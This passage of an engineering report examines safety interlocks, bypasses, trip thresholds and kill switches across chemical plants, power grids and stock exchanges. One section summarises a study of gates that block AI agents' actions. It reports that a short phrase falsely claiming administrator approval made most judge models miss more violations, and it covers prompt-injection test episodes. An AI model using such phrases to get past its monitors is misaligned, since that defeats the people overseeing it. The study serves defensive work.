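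People start many of these shutdowns. Of the 779 scrams NukeWorker has logged since 2011, 315 were manual and 464 were automatic. The NRC's main indicator is the number of unplanned scrams of both kinds per 7,000 hours of operation, according to *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, which Riti (2026) wrote on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group.

Counting manual trips could make staff hesitate to shut down a reactor when in doubt. Riti recalls that an earlier indicator, which counted scrams with a loss of normal cooling, raised concerns about unintended effects on operators' decisions. A software company that counted every unwanted trip against its on-call engineers could make them hesitate in the same way.

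### An interlock that staff learned to bypass

In 2008 an interlock that got in the way of normal work contributed to a fatal explosion at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), describes a 4,500-gallon vessel in which staff broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide that releases heat as it decomposes. The vessel was supposed to contain hot solvent before any methomyl was added, so that the methomyl would be diluted and break down quickly instead of building up.

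An interlock kept the feed valve shut until the solvent reached 135 °C. Engineers had set the minimum at 85 °C, but they raised it and added a heater after early runs failed to break down enough methomyl. More than one employee told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130 °C, so during start-ups some staff bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand when the solvent was five to ten degrees short. The reaction supplied the remaining heat without causing an explosion, and the shortcut became a habit. ISHN, a safety magazine, quotes the Board as saying that managers knew of earlier bypasses.

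On 28 August the staff were restarting the unit with a new control system. They bypassed the temperature interlock as usual. Programmers had also left a bypass on a second interlock, which checked that liquid was circulating. This time nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Faults elsewhere had also raised the methomyl content of the feed from the normal 22% to as much as 40%.

The staff began feeding the nearly empty vessel at about 4 a.m. When they started the circulation pump that evening, the temperature was between 60 and 65 °C. It then began to rise. The heat was coming from the methomyl and a related chemical, but the operator thought the heater was working normally, although its steam valve was closed. A high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. Two workers went to investigate and were near the vessel when it exploded eight minutes later. Both died of their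 injuries.

The bypass disabled the interlock at every temperature, including 60 °C. It had seemed safe because the solvent had always been only a few degrees too cold. Bayer could have repaired the heater or allowed an exception only when the solvent was within ten degrees of the limit. Its safety reviewers did neither because they assumed the interlock was always active and apparently did not know about the heater.

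The Board cites a standard that requires a key lock or password on every bypass switch. Its report is inconsistent about whether the plant complied. One part describes a password that the control-room staff did not have, while another attributes the bypass to a lack of password control. In either case, a password only limits who can use a bypass. The operator also needs to make active bypasses visible and decide when they expire. TRTR, an organization of research reactors, reports that staff at Penn State's reactor ran a power pulse in February 2025 with a required monitoring channel bypassed, so they have no record of the pulse's power.

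The Bayer unit also had an analyser that sampled the air at 16 points for methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas. It had malfunctioned in May, giving false alarms, and technicians had not fixed it by August. On the night of the explosion, staff in the emergency centre did not know it was out of service and assumed it would warn them of a leak. A distrusted monitor that has been switched off can thus be worse than none if the people who rely on it don't know it is off.

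### When blocking changes what happens next

At Bayer, the interlock led people to change their behaviour in a way that defeated it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, July 2026) studies a related problem in AI agents that send emails, move money and edit files. Before each action takes effect, a gate either blocks it or lets it through. The gate relies on a judge, usually another AI model, to score how likely the action is to break a rule.

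Ray first considers a fixed test, where blocking one action does not affect later ones. Each rate of missed violations then has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and these pairs form an exact frontier. A gate reaches this frontier by blocking the actions whose evidence is most typical of violations relative to harmless actions. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics.

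The same reasoning applies to a disable condition. Take an invented monitor with three readings:

| Reading | Healthy component | Faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 5% |
| Medium | 9% | 15% |
| High | 1% | 80% |

An interlock that trips only on high readings misses 20% of faults and trips unnecessarily in 1% of healthy checks. If it also trips on medium readings, it misses 5% of faults and trips in 10% of healthy checks. If it trips on high readings and a random half of medium readings, the rates are 12.5% and 5.5%. Compared with any of these three rules, no other rule based on this reading can lower one rate without raising the other, so the operator needs a better signal to reduce both.

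The frontier is no longer sufficient once blocking changes later behaviour. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one system stops safely, while the other tries a new violation and so needs more interventions to stay safe. Records from ungated runs contain no blocks, so no analysis of those records can distinguish the two systems.

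Ray's decision rule accounts for this with an extra term, Γ, which is the expected future cost after a block minus the expected future cost after letting the action through. In the notation used above, the gate should block when

p ≥ (C_off + Γ) / (C_off + C_harm).

If Γ is zero, this is the ordinary cost rule. If switching off Ash's router would probably cause trouble for Cedar and add $1,000 of later costs, the threshold would double from 5% to 10%. If switching it off instead saved $500 later, the threshold would fall to 2.5%.

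A gate can also perform better by using a record of its past decisions. In a small two-step model where an agent may retry after a block, Ray limited the risk of an unsafe outcome to 5%. A gate that used the whole history had an expected cost of 0.551, compared with 1.137 for a fixed threshold.

Ray also ran an AI agent through 949 test episodes containing hidden instructions meant to make it do something harmful. The agent went through them first without a gate and then with each of two gates.

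| | No gate | Stricter gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | None | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four actions in five. The lighter gate did little damage to the agent's work, but its reduction in attacks was not statistically significant.

A separate comparison of 389 matched tasks showed that gates can also lead to new failures. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but five others succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray treats the new failures as proof that blocking altered the agent's later actions, although some could reflect ordinary variation between runs.

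A trial in which the breaker records measurements but never opens cannot show how the rest of the system would have responded to a trip. The operator therefore also needs trials in which the breaker does open, perhaps on a small share of traffic.

### Components whose failure rates keep changing

The numerical grades in IEC 61511 depend on evidence about how often parts fail. For a level 4 function, engineers must either demonstrate explicitly, by analysis and testing, that it meets the target, or have both extensive operating experience in a similar environment and enough failure data on the hardware. IEC also notes that many systematic failures, which come from flaws in design or software rather than wear, can only be judged qualitatively.

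Most errors of a learned component are systematic in this sense. Identical copies usually make the same mistake on the same input, so voting between three copies of one model gives little protection. Different models may also share weaknesses. Ray added a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval to the text that 11 judges saw. For eight of them, this raised the share of missed violations by 20 to 60 percentage points.

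An operator who does not know how often the judges' errors coincide can calculate only a range for the error rates of their combined vote. Ray derives limits for a gate that blocks if any judge objects. For two judges that each have 1% error rates, the chance of a missed violation is between zero and 1%, depending on how often they miss the same cases, and the chance of a false block is between 1% and 2%. If the judges always err together, both chances are 1%, the same as with one judge.

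The base rate is also uncertain, and it strongly affects how likely an alarm is to be real. With the monitor described earlier, 9% of alarms are real if one check in 10,000 is faulty, 50% if one in 1,000 is, and 1% if one in 100,000 is. With a threshold of 5%, an alarm would justify a trip in the first two cases but not the third. An operator can reasonably assume a higher rate for a while after retraining a model or changing its data source, and so act on weaker evidence.

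Unwanted trips are easy to measure because a healthy component provides thousands of checks a day. Missed trips are much harder to measure because they can happen only when the component is faulty. If a monitor catches all of 300 deliberately introduced faults, the operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the operator would need it to catch all of about 3,000. Retraining the component may introduce new kinds of fault that these tests did not cover.

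Ray's experiments also had too few examples of violations. When Ray set the limit on missed violations at 5%, all 23 judges ended up with a setting that blocked everything. The benchmark contained only 35 violations, and each calibration used about half of them. The statistical method needs at least 19 violations to certify a 5% limit, so even a perfect judge would have failed. At a limit of 10%, one judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

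Ray's guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble those in the calibration set. That assumption can fail if an adaptive component changes or an attacker deliberately breaks it. The rules on reset, bypasses and independent measurement remain useful in both cases because they do not depend on an estimated failure rate.

IEC also requires engineers to look for safe states that become dangerous in combination, such as several vessels releasing gas into the same flare system at once. Fallbacks can also combine dangerously. If Ash's and Birch's fixed tables both sent their extra traffic to Cedar, they could overload it, even though either table might be safe alone. Similarly, many devices disconnecting at once can destabilize an electricity grid.

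## When many local protections trip together: electricity grids

Devices on an electricity grid affect each other through frequency and voltage. Frequency, normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, rises when generators produce more than customers use and falls when they produce less. Voltage varies from place to place. Disconnecting a device changes both, so a switch that protects one machine can disturb many others.

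### How a relay decides

On a grid, a circuit breaker is a heavy-duty switch controlled by a protective relay, which measures the current and voltage and signals the breaker to open. The simplest relay trips when the current stays above a limit for a set time.

Many relays on long transmission lines instead divide voltage by current to get the impedance, in ohms. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops. The impedance also indicates roughly how far away the fault is, because each kilometre of wire adds to it. On a hypothetical 100-kilometre line with 0.4 ohms per kilometre, a reading of 20 ohms suggests a short circuit 50 kilometres away. The relay might trip at once below 32 ohms, which covers the nearest 80% of the line. It might wait 0.4 seconds between 32 and 48 ohms, and 1.5 seconds between 48 and 90 ohms, where the fault is probably on a neighbouring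 line.

Engineers call a relay dependable if it trips when it should, and secure if it trips only when it should. Grid engineers have traditionally favoured dependability because an uninterrupted short circuit can destroy equipment, while losing one line usually does little harm as long as other lines can carry its power. This reasoning holds only if trips happen one at a time.

The waiting times let the device nearest the fault act first while the others wait as backup, which is called selective coordination. Suppose a line from a substation has three breakers in a row, and their relays wait 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 seconds, with the shortest delay at the far end. A short circuit beyond the last breaker sends the same current through all three. If the last breaker opens, the current stops, the other relays reset and only the customers beyond it lose power. If it sticks, the middle breaker opens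 0.3 seconds later and more customers lose power. The drawback is that faults close to the substation, where the current is strongest, last longest.

### How often relays get it wrong

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, tracks how often protection systems misoperate in each region. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that the rate is the number of misoperations divided by all protection system operations. WECC, the regional body for western North America, counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the rate in the MRO region, in the middle of the continent, was nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, and projects a similar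 rate for 2025.

NERC counts unnecessary trips, failures to trip and slow trips all as misoperations, so the rate does not separate dependability from security. The rate also does not measure the chance that a given relay will fail in a given year, because a relay that correctly does not trip adds to neither the numerator nor the denominator. It covers only the grid's own protection, but in several of the largest disturbances, most of the damage came from generators' or customers' equipment that operated as its settings required.

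### Ohio in 2003 and California in 2016

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario, with a loss of about 61,800 megawatts (MW) of load. The joint US-Canadian task force traced the start of the uncontrolled cascade to 4:05:57 p.m., when a relay opened the Sammis–Star line in Ohio. Other lines had already failed, so Sammis–Star was carrying far more current than usual at a reduced voltage. This put the relay's reading in its most distant backup zone, even though there was no short circuit on the line.

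The same thing can happen on the invented line. If it runs at 345 kilovolts, each wire is at about 199 kilovolts to ground, and a normal current of 1,000 amperes gives a reading of 199 ohms. At 2,200 amperes and 90% of normal voltage, the reading falls to about 81 ohms, and the relay would trip after 1.5 seconds, as it would for a distant fault. An overloaded line can often run for minutes before it is damaged, which would give staff time to reduce the load. In 2003 the power from Sammis–Star shifted to other lines and overloaded them too, and within about seven minutes most of the affected area had lost electricity. NERC later required relays on important lines to tolerate loads of up to 150% of the line's emergency rating.

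The Blue Cut fire in southern California caused a different kind of mass trip on 16 August 2016. Smoke and flames short-circuited a 500-kilovolt line. The line's protection cleared the fault in about 0.04 seconds, but almost 1,200 MW of solar generation stopped. NERC attributed about 700 MW of this loss to an error in measuring frequency. Solar panels feed the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. The short circuit briefly distorted the voltage wave, which led many inverters to calculate that the frequency had fallen below 57 Hz when it had stayed close to 60. They tripped immediately because their settings included no delay.

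Another 450 MW or so of output stopped because the inverters were set to pause when voltage fell below 90% of normal. These inverters had not misread the voltage, so better measurement alone would not have kept them running. The wrong frequency reading was a common-cause failure, since the inverters shared one method of measurement, and waiting a few seconds before tripping would have prevented it.

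### Data centres that left the grid together

On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* reports that about 1,500 MW of data-centre load, and no other load, then dropped off the grid. After a fault, automatic controls usually try to reconnect the line, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so three reconnection attempts at each end of the line resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly within 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time the nearby voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

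Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such a dip, and many then return to the grid within moments. But some also had a control that counted dips and, typically after three in one minute, moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came less than 16 seconds after the first, at which point about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

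Reconnecting the line automatically and disconnecting from an unreliable supply after three dips are both sensible policies, but nobody had planned for their combined effect. The manual reset, which machine-safety standards require after an emergency stop, also made the imbalance last longer. The grid could absorb the imbalance that evening. Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 107% of normal, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it.

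A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in that region, a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres with 2,970 MW of load switched to backup power. With less power flowing through the grid, the voltage rose, which made data centres with another 1,099 MW of load disconnect. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Staff reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. NERC allows 30.

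Nearly all the load lost in 2024 disconnected in response to the original fault, whereas in 2026 the first wave of disconnections triggered the second. Such a chain can continue after the original fault has cleared.

### The Iberian blackout

Such a chain brought down the grids of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission operators, gives this sequence:

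| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation lost in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW lost across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three losses totaled 2,010 MW in 20 seconds. The blackout was complete by 12:33:29. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports a lost load of 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in Spain.

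The chain depended on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it holds the voltage down. When generators that had been absorbing reactive power disconnected, the grid lost that absorption as well as their output, so the voltage rose and more generators reached their disconnection limits. Each limit protected one plant from overvoltage, but together they disconnected the plants that were keeping the voltage down.

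ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause, and faulty protection was only part of the problem. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they didn't absorb more when voltage rose. Some conventional plants also absorbed less than the rules required. Staff could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but had to do so by hand. Only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

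Digital Substation reports at least ten protection trips that did not meet the requirements. Some units tripped instantly on a voltage measured away from the point where they joined the grid, so a brief surge on their own side was enough to trip them. Many solar installations under 1 MW also disconnected, and local network operators could not see the installations' output in real time.

Both countries had a last-resort system that automatically disconnects customers when frequency falls. It operated as planned but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was high voltage. Disconnecting customers brings generation and demand closer together. It also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further, so a fallback designed for one kind of failure can make another worse.

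### Rules for staying connected

Early rules for small generators on local networks favoured quick disconnection. The 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, required them to disconnect within a fraction of a second when voltage fell below half its normal value. This made it less likely that a rooftop system would keep a broken line live while crews repaired it. The rule did little harm while such generators were few, but once they supplied a large share of the power, their simultaneous disconnection became a danger too.

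The 2018 edition therefore added ride-through requirements, under which equipment must stay connected through disturbances of a stated depth and duration. IEEE 2800, published in 2022, sets similar requirements for solar, wind and battery plants on the transmission network. IEEE standards become binding only when a regulator or grid operator adopts them. NERC has its own standard for these plants, PRC-029. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that a revised version passed its final ballot that month.

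Regulators are now extending the idea to data centres. The Texas rule, in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), took effect on 1 August. ERCOT runs most of the state's grid, and it had recorded many events since October 2022 in which data centres or similar loads dropped out during ordinary voltage disturbances. The rule sets these minimum times:

| Voltage, as a share of normal | Must stay connected for at least |
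|---|---|
| Above 120% | No minimum |
| Above 110%, up to 120% | 1 second |
| 90% to 110% | Indefinitely |
| 80% to below 90% | 2 seconds |
| 50% to below 80% | 0.5 seconds |
| 35% to below 50% | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35% | 0.15 seconds |

A site may draw less power during a deep dip, but in most cases it must return to at least 90% of its consumption before the dip within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Protection that acts on frequency must not rely on an instantaneous reading, which would rule out the error that tripped the inverters in 2016.

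The rule also forbids sites from disconnecting solely because they have counted a certain number of dips, if they were required to ride through each one. If equipment cannot work without such a counter, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds. The 2024 Virginia fault produced six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 0.066 seconds, so a compliant site would have had to stay connected throughout.

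Outside these limits, owners may disconnect to protect their equipment, but under the rule they must set their protection as tolerantly as the equipment allows. If a site fails to ride through a disturbance, its owner must find the cause and submit a plan to correct it. If ERCOT judges that the site poses an imminent risk, it can order the site off the grid until the site can comply.

While the rule was being drafted, opponents questioned whether suitable equipment existed and whether ERCOT had any authority over customers. Technology companies said the rule could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. The rule exempts sites that were already running by 14 November 2025, and some that had signed agreements by then, unless they later make large changes. Much of the load that caused the earlier events can therefore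 keep its old settings.

On 16 November, PJM (2026) proposed stricter rules. New computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to comply to connect, and existing sites would have a year to comply, starting on 16 January 2027 or when they begin commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), presented in September, sets out voltage limits that closely resemble those in Texas. Dominion, the utility in northern Virginia, separately asks certain large customers to ride through at least six automatic reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each.

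National rules will take longer. In July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first standards for computing loads by the end of 2026 (National Law Review, *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers*, 2026). NERC submitted proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). PJM does not expect NERC's minimum ride-through limits until 2027. A draft NERC white paper recommends the Texas rule as a baseline, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*.

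### A thousand controllers, one threshold

Ride-through rules specify when each device must not trip, but they do not prevent all the devices from tripping at once when a disturbance exceeds the limits. Staggering the settings can help, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose 1,000 controllers each manage 1 MW of load and disconnect it when voltage falls below 90% of normal. Each disconnection raises the shared voltage by 0.02 percentage points. A fault elsewhere pulls the voltage down to 88%. All 1,000 controllers trip, and the voltage jumps by 20 points to 108%, although a rise of two points would have brought it back to 90%.

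If each controller instead has its own threshold, from 89.99% for the first and 89.98% for the second down to 80% for the last, about 200 controllers trip at 88% and the voltage settles at 92%. If the delays are also staggered, from 0.01 seconds for the first controller and 0.02 for the second up to ten seconds for the last, each trip raises the voltage before the next controller acts. The trips stop after 67 controllers, in about two thirds of a second, because the voltage has risen above the next controller's threshold.

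| Settings | Controllers that trip | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no delay | 1,000 | 108% |
| Staggered thresholds | 200 | 92% |
| Staggered thresholds and delays | 67 | 89.3% |

Delays also help with very short dips. If the voltage recovered after 0.06 seconds, at most six controllers would trip. Giving every controller the same 0.15-second delay would prevent those trips too, but all 1,000 would still trip together if the dip lasted longer than that.

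The example works because each trip relieves the condition that caused it, whereas in Spain each trip made the condition worse. Suppose 1,000 generators disconnect at high voltage, with thresholds spread evenly from 110% to 120%, and a disturbance raises the voltage to 111%. The first 100 trip. If each trip raises the voltage by 0.005 points, those 100 cause about 50 more, which cause 25 more, and the chain stops at about 200 trips. If each trip raises it by 0.02 points, the first 100 cause 200 more, those cause 400 more, and soon all 1,000 are off. The chain stops early only if each trip causes, on average, less than one other. Staggered delays would slow the second chain, which helps if something else can lower the voltage in time. Automatic shunt reactors might have done so in Spain, but the manually operated ones could not.

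### Applying this to operator-local switches

Routers run by independent operators can trip together even if nobody sends a fleet-wide command. Suppose 1,000 companies copy Ash's disable condition, which trips the router when too many requests are slow. A rush for concert tickets slows requests everywhere, and all 1,000 healthy routers switch to their fixed tables within the same half minute. Each company's switch affects only its own router, but the combined effect on traffic is the same as if someone had disabled the whole fleet.

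The companies could avoid this by agreeing on a range of thresholds and delays, from which each picks its own values at random. They would not need a central service during a trip. They should pick new values from time to time. Otherwise, the company with the most sensitive settings will have most of the unwanted trips. A ride-through rule would also help, such as one that forbids a trip for any slowdown shorter than 20 seconds.

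Staggering keeps components running longer when they really are faulty. If a bad update broke all 1,000 controllers in the example and pushed the signal past every threshold, the staggered delays would keep them running five seconds longer on average, and the last one ten seconds longer. A milder fault that moved the signal only a fifth of the way through the range of thresholds would leave 800 of them on indefinitely. A five-second delay may not matter for a ticket router, but it could matter a great deal for a component that transfers money or operates machinery.

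The operator can reduce this drawback by staggering responses to some signals but not others. Slow requests may come from conditions that everyone shares, so responses to them are good candidates for staggering. A thousandfold mismatch between Birch's published response times and the ones Ash measures means that Ash's router is working from bad data, and Ash gains nothing by waiting just because other companies are. A limit for severe harm should also apply without extra delay. But if every company reads the same feed, even a mismatch like this can appear everywhere at once, so the fallback must be able to handle all of them switching at the same time.

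Reconnection needs to be staggered as well. NERC warns that large loads can upset the grid again if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way, and it advises grid operators to agree beforehand on how quickly the loads return. It also advises them to require models of how large loads respond to disturbances, and to study how much load a single fault could remove. The owner of one data centre cannot do that study alone, because the result depends on the settings its neighbours have chosen.

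## Trading halts and kill switches in securities markets

Like a grid operator, a stock exchange depends on automated equipment that other companies own and configure. Trading firms' algorithms send it orders faster than anyone can review them, and one faulty algorithm can move prices for everybody. Regulators therefore require several layers of control, which different organizations run and different measurements trigger. The US layers work as follows:

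| Layer | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limits and kill switch | The trading firm or its broker | An order that is too large, badly priced or duplicated, or that exceeds a capital limit | One order, one algorithm or the whole firm |
| Exchange's kill switch | The exchange | A limit the firm has set, or the firm's request | One firm's orders on that exchange |
| Price band and pause | All exchanges; the stock's listing exchange declares the pause | A price too far from its recent average | One stock |
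| Market-wide halt | All exchanges | The S&P 500 share index falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | All stocks |

The first two layers can identify whose orders are causing trouble. The last two measure only prices, so they also work when nobody knows the cause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router led to a loss of more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator.

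The router took each customer's order, called a parent, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. It still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

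When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not tell the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

Between 8:01 and the market opening, an internal program sent Knight staff 97 emails that contained evidence of the fault. The emails mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

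After the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, raised no automatic alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and could not block orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. The account's legitimate uses might have required a higher limit, but at that rate even an automatic stop at $100 million would have triggered within about 41 seconds.

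Staff looked for the cause on the live system while the losses grew. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made the fault worse because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. They could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the router, without first finding the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies if they lost too much money.

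Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Today's price bands were not yet in force, and they might have missed much of the damage. They compare each price with the average over the previous five minutes, so a stock that drifts 10% over 45 minutes can stay within a 5% band throughout. Knight needed a control that compared the router's output with its input.

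### What firms must be able to stop

Knight had broken rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC introduced in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010). The rule applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or let customers do so through them. Their controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, appear to have the wrong price or size, or appear to duplicate earlier orders. A tool that only reports positions after the trades, like Knight's, does not meet this requirement. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

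Article 12 of the European Union's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. A firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, so that it can stop one algorithm and leave the others running.

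According to *Kill functionality* (2017), by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a single decision must be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders, or any subset of them, at once. The firm may combine several switches with written procedures and does not need one button connected to all its software.

In February 2026 ESMA (2026) issued a non-binding briefing for national regulators on how to supervise algorithmic trading. The briefing, reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), addresses Knight's fault by saying that firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, because a looping algorithm can send any number of child orders that are each within the limits. It also says that a firm that buys its algorithm from another company must be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

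The briefing also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader, from hard blocks, which the trader cannot override. The briefing came from a review that followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares had created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader overrode the warnings on the rest, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

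ESMA warns that small recalibrations of a learning algorithm can add up to a major, untested change. It says firms should consider new tests after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. According to the copy published by AFM, the Dutch markets regulator, ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise that control's limits. Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithms in real time.

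Exchanges have their own duties under a companion regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). They must limit how many orders each member sends per second and have ways to manage volatility. The regulation also gives them a kill switch to use when, for example, a member has lost the technical ability to delete its own orders. In 2025 ESMA proposed a revised version that would require exchanges to set up trading halts, price limits or similar mechanisms, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*. The draft also sets clearer requirements for disclosing the settings, according to PostTrade 360's *ESMA finalises MiFIR standards on volume cap, SIs and circuit breakers*.

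India has gone further in letting exchanges disable a single algorithm. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's markets regulator, requires each order from an algorithm to carry an exchange-issued identifier. The exchange must be able to use a kill switch on all orders with a given identifier, and SEBI expects the switch to act automatically when preset conditions are met. After several postponements, the rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, the date set by SEBI (2025).

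A provider that sells an algorithm whose logic users cannot see must register it again whenever that logic changes. This rule is hard to apply to a model that keeps learning, because the circular does not specify whether retraining counts as a change in logic. The exchange can still use the identifier to stop such a model without knowing how it works.

### Price bands on single stocks

US exchanges adopted common price bands, known as limit up-limit down, after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee that runs the system, gives the current band widths. Tier 1 covers the stocks in two large-company indexes and many heavily traded funds, and tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

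| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Price bands limit how far a stock may trade from a reference price, which is the average of its trades in the previous five minutes. For example, a tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 may trade between $23.75 and $26.25, a band of 5% on either side. The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for tier 1 stocks and for tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less.

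The price band blocks trades at prices outside its limits. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid to buy rises to the upper one, the stock enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at the limit. If they don't, the listing exchange must pause trading in the stock for five minutes.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states, of which 10,763 (11.1%) led to trading pauses. Without the 15-second wait, the same rule would have paused trading about nine times as often. Limit states and pauses both rose by more than a fifth from 2024, but the committee saw no need to change the bands. Its figures do not show how many of the pauses were unwanted.

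The worst day for unwanted pauses was 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the opening, and SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. The average in 2025 was 43 a day. Most of the pauses in 2015 involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused, so traders could not reliably value the baskets or hedge their purchases. Many traders withdrew, and some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings, which caused more pauses.

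The affected securities paused an average of 2.7 times each because reopening did not restore normal trading. Exchanges have since changed the procedure. After a pause, the listing exchange collects orders and holds an auction to find the single price at which the most shares can trade. If buyers and sellers are too far apart in price, it extends the pause and accepts a wider range of prices. Other exchanges must wait for this auction rather than resume separately at prices that may be badly wrong.

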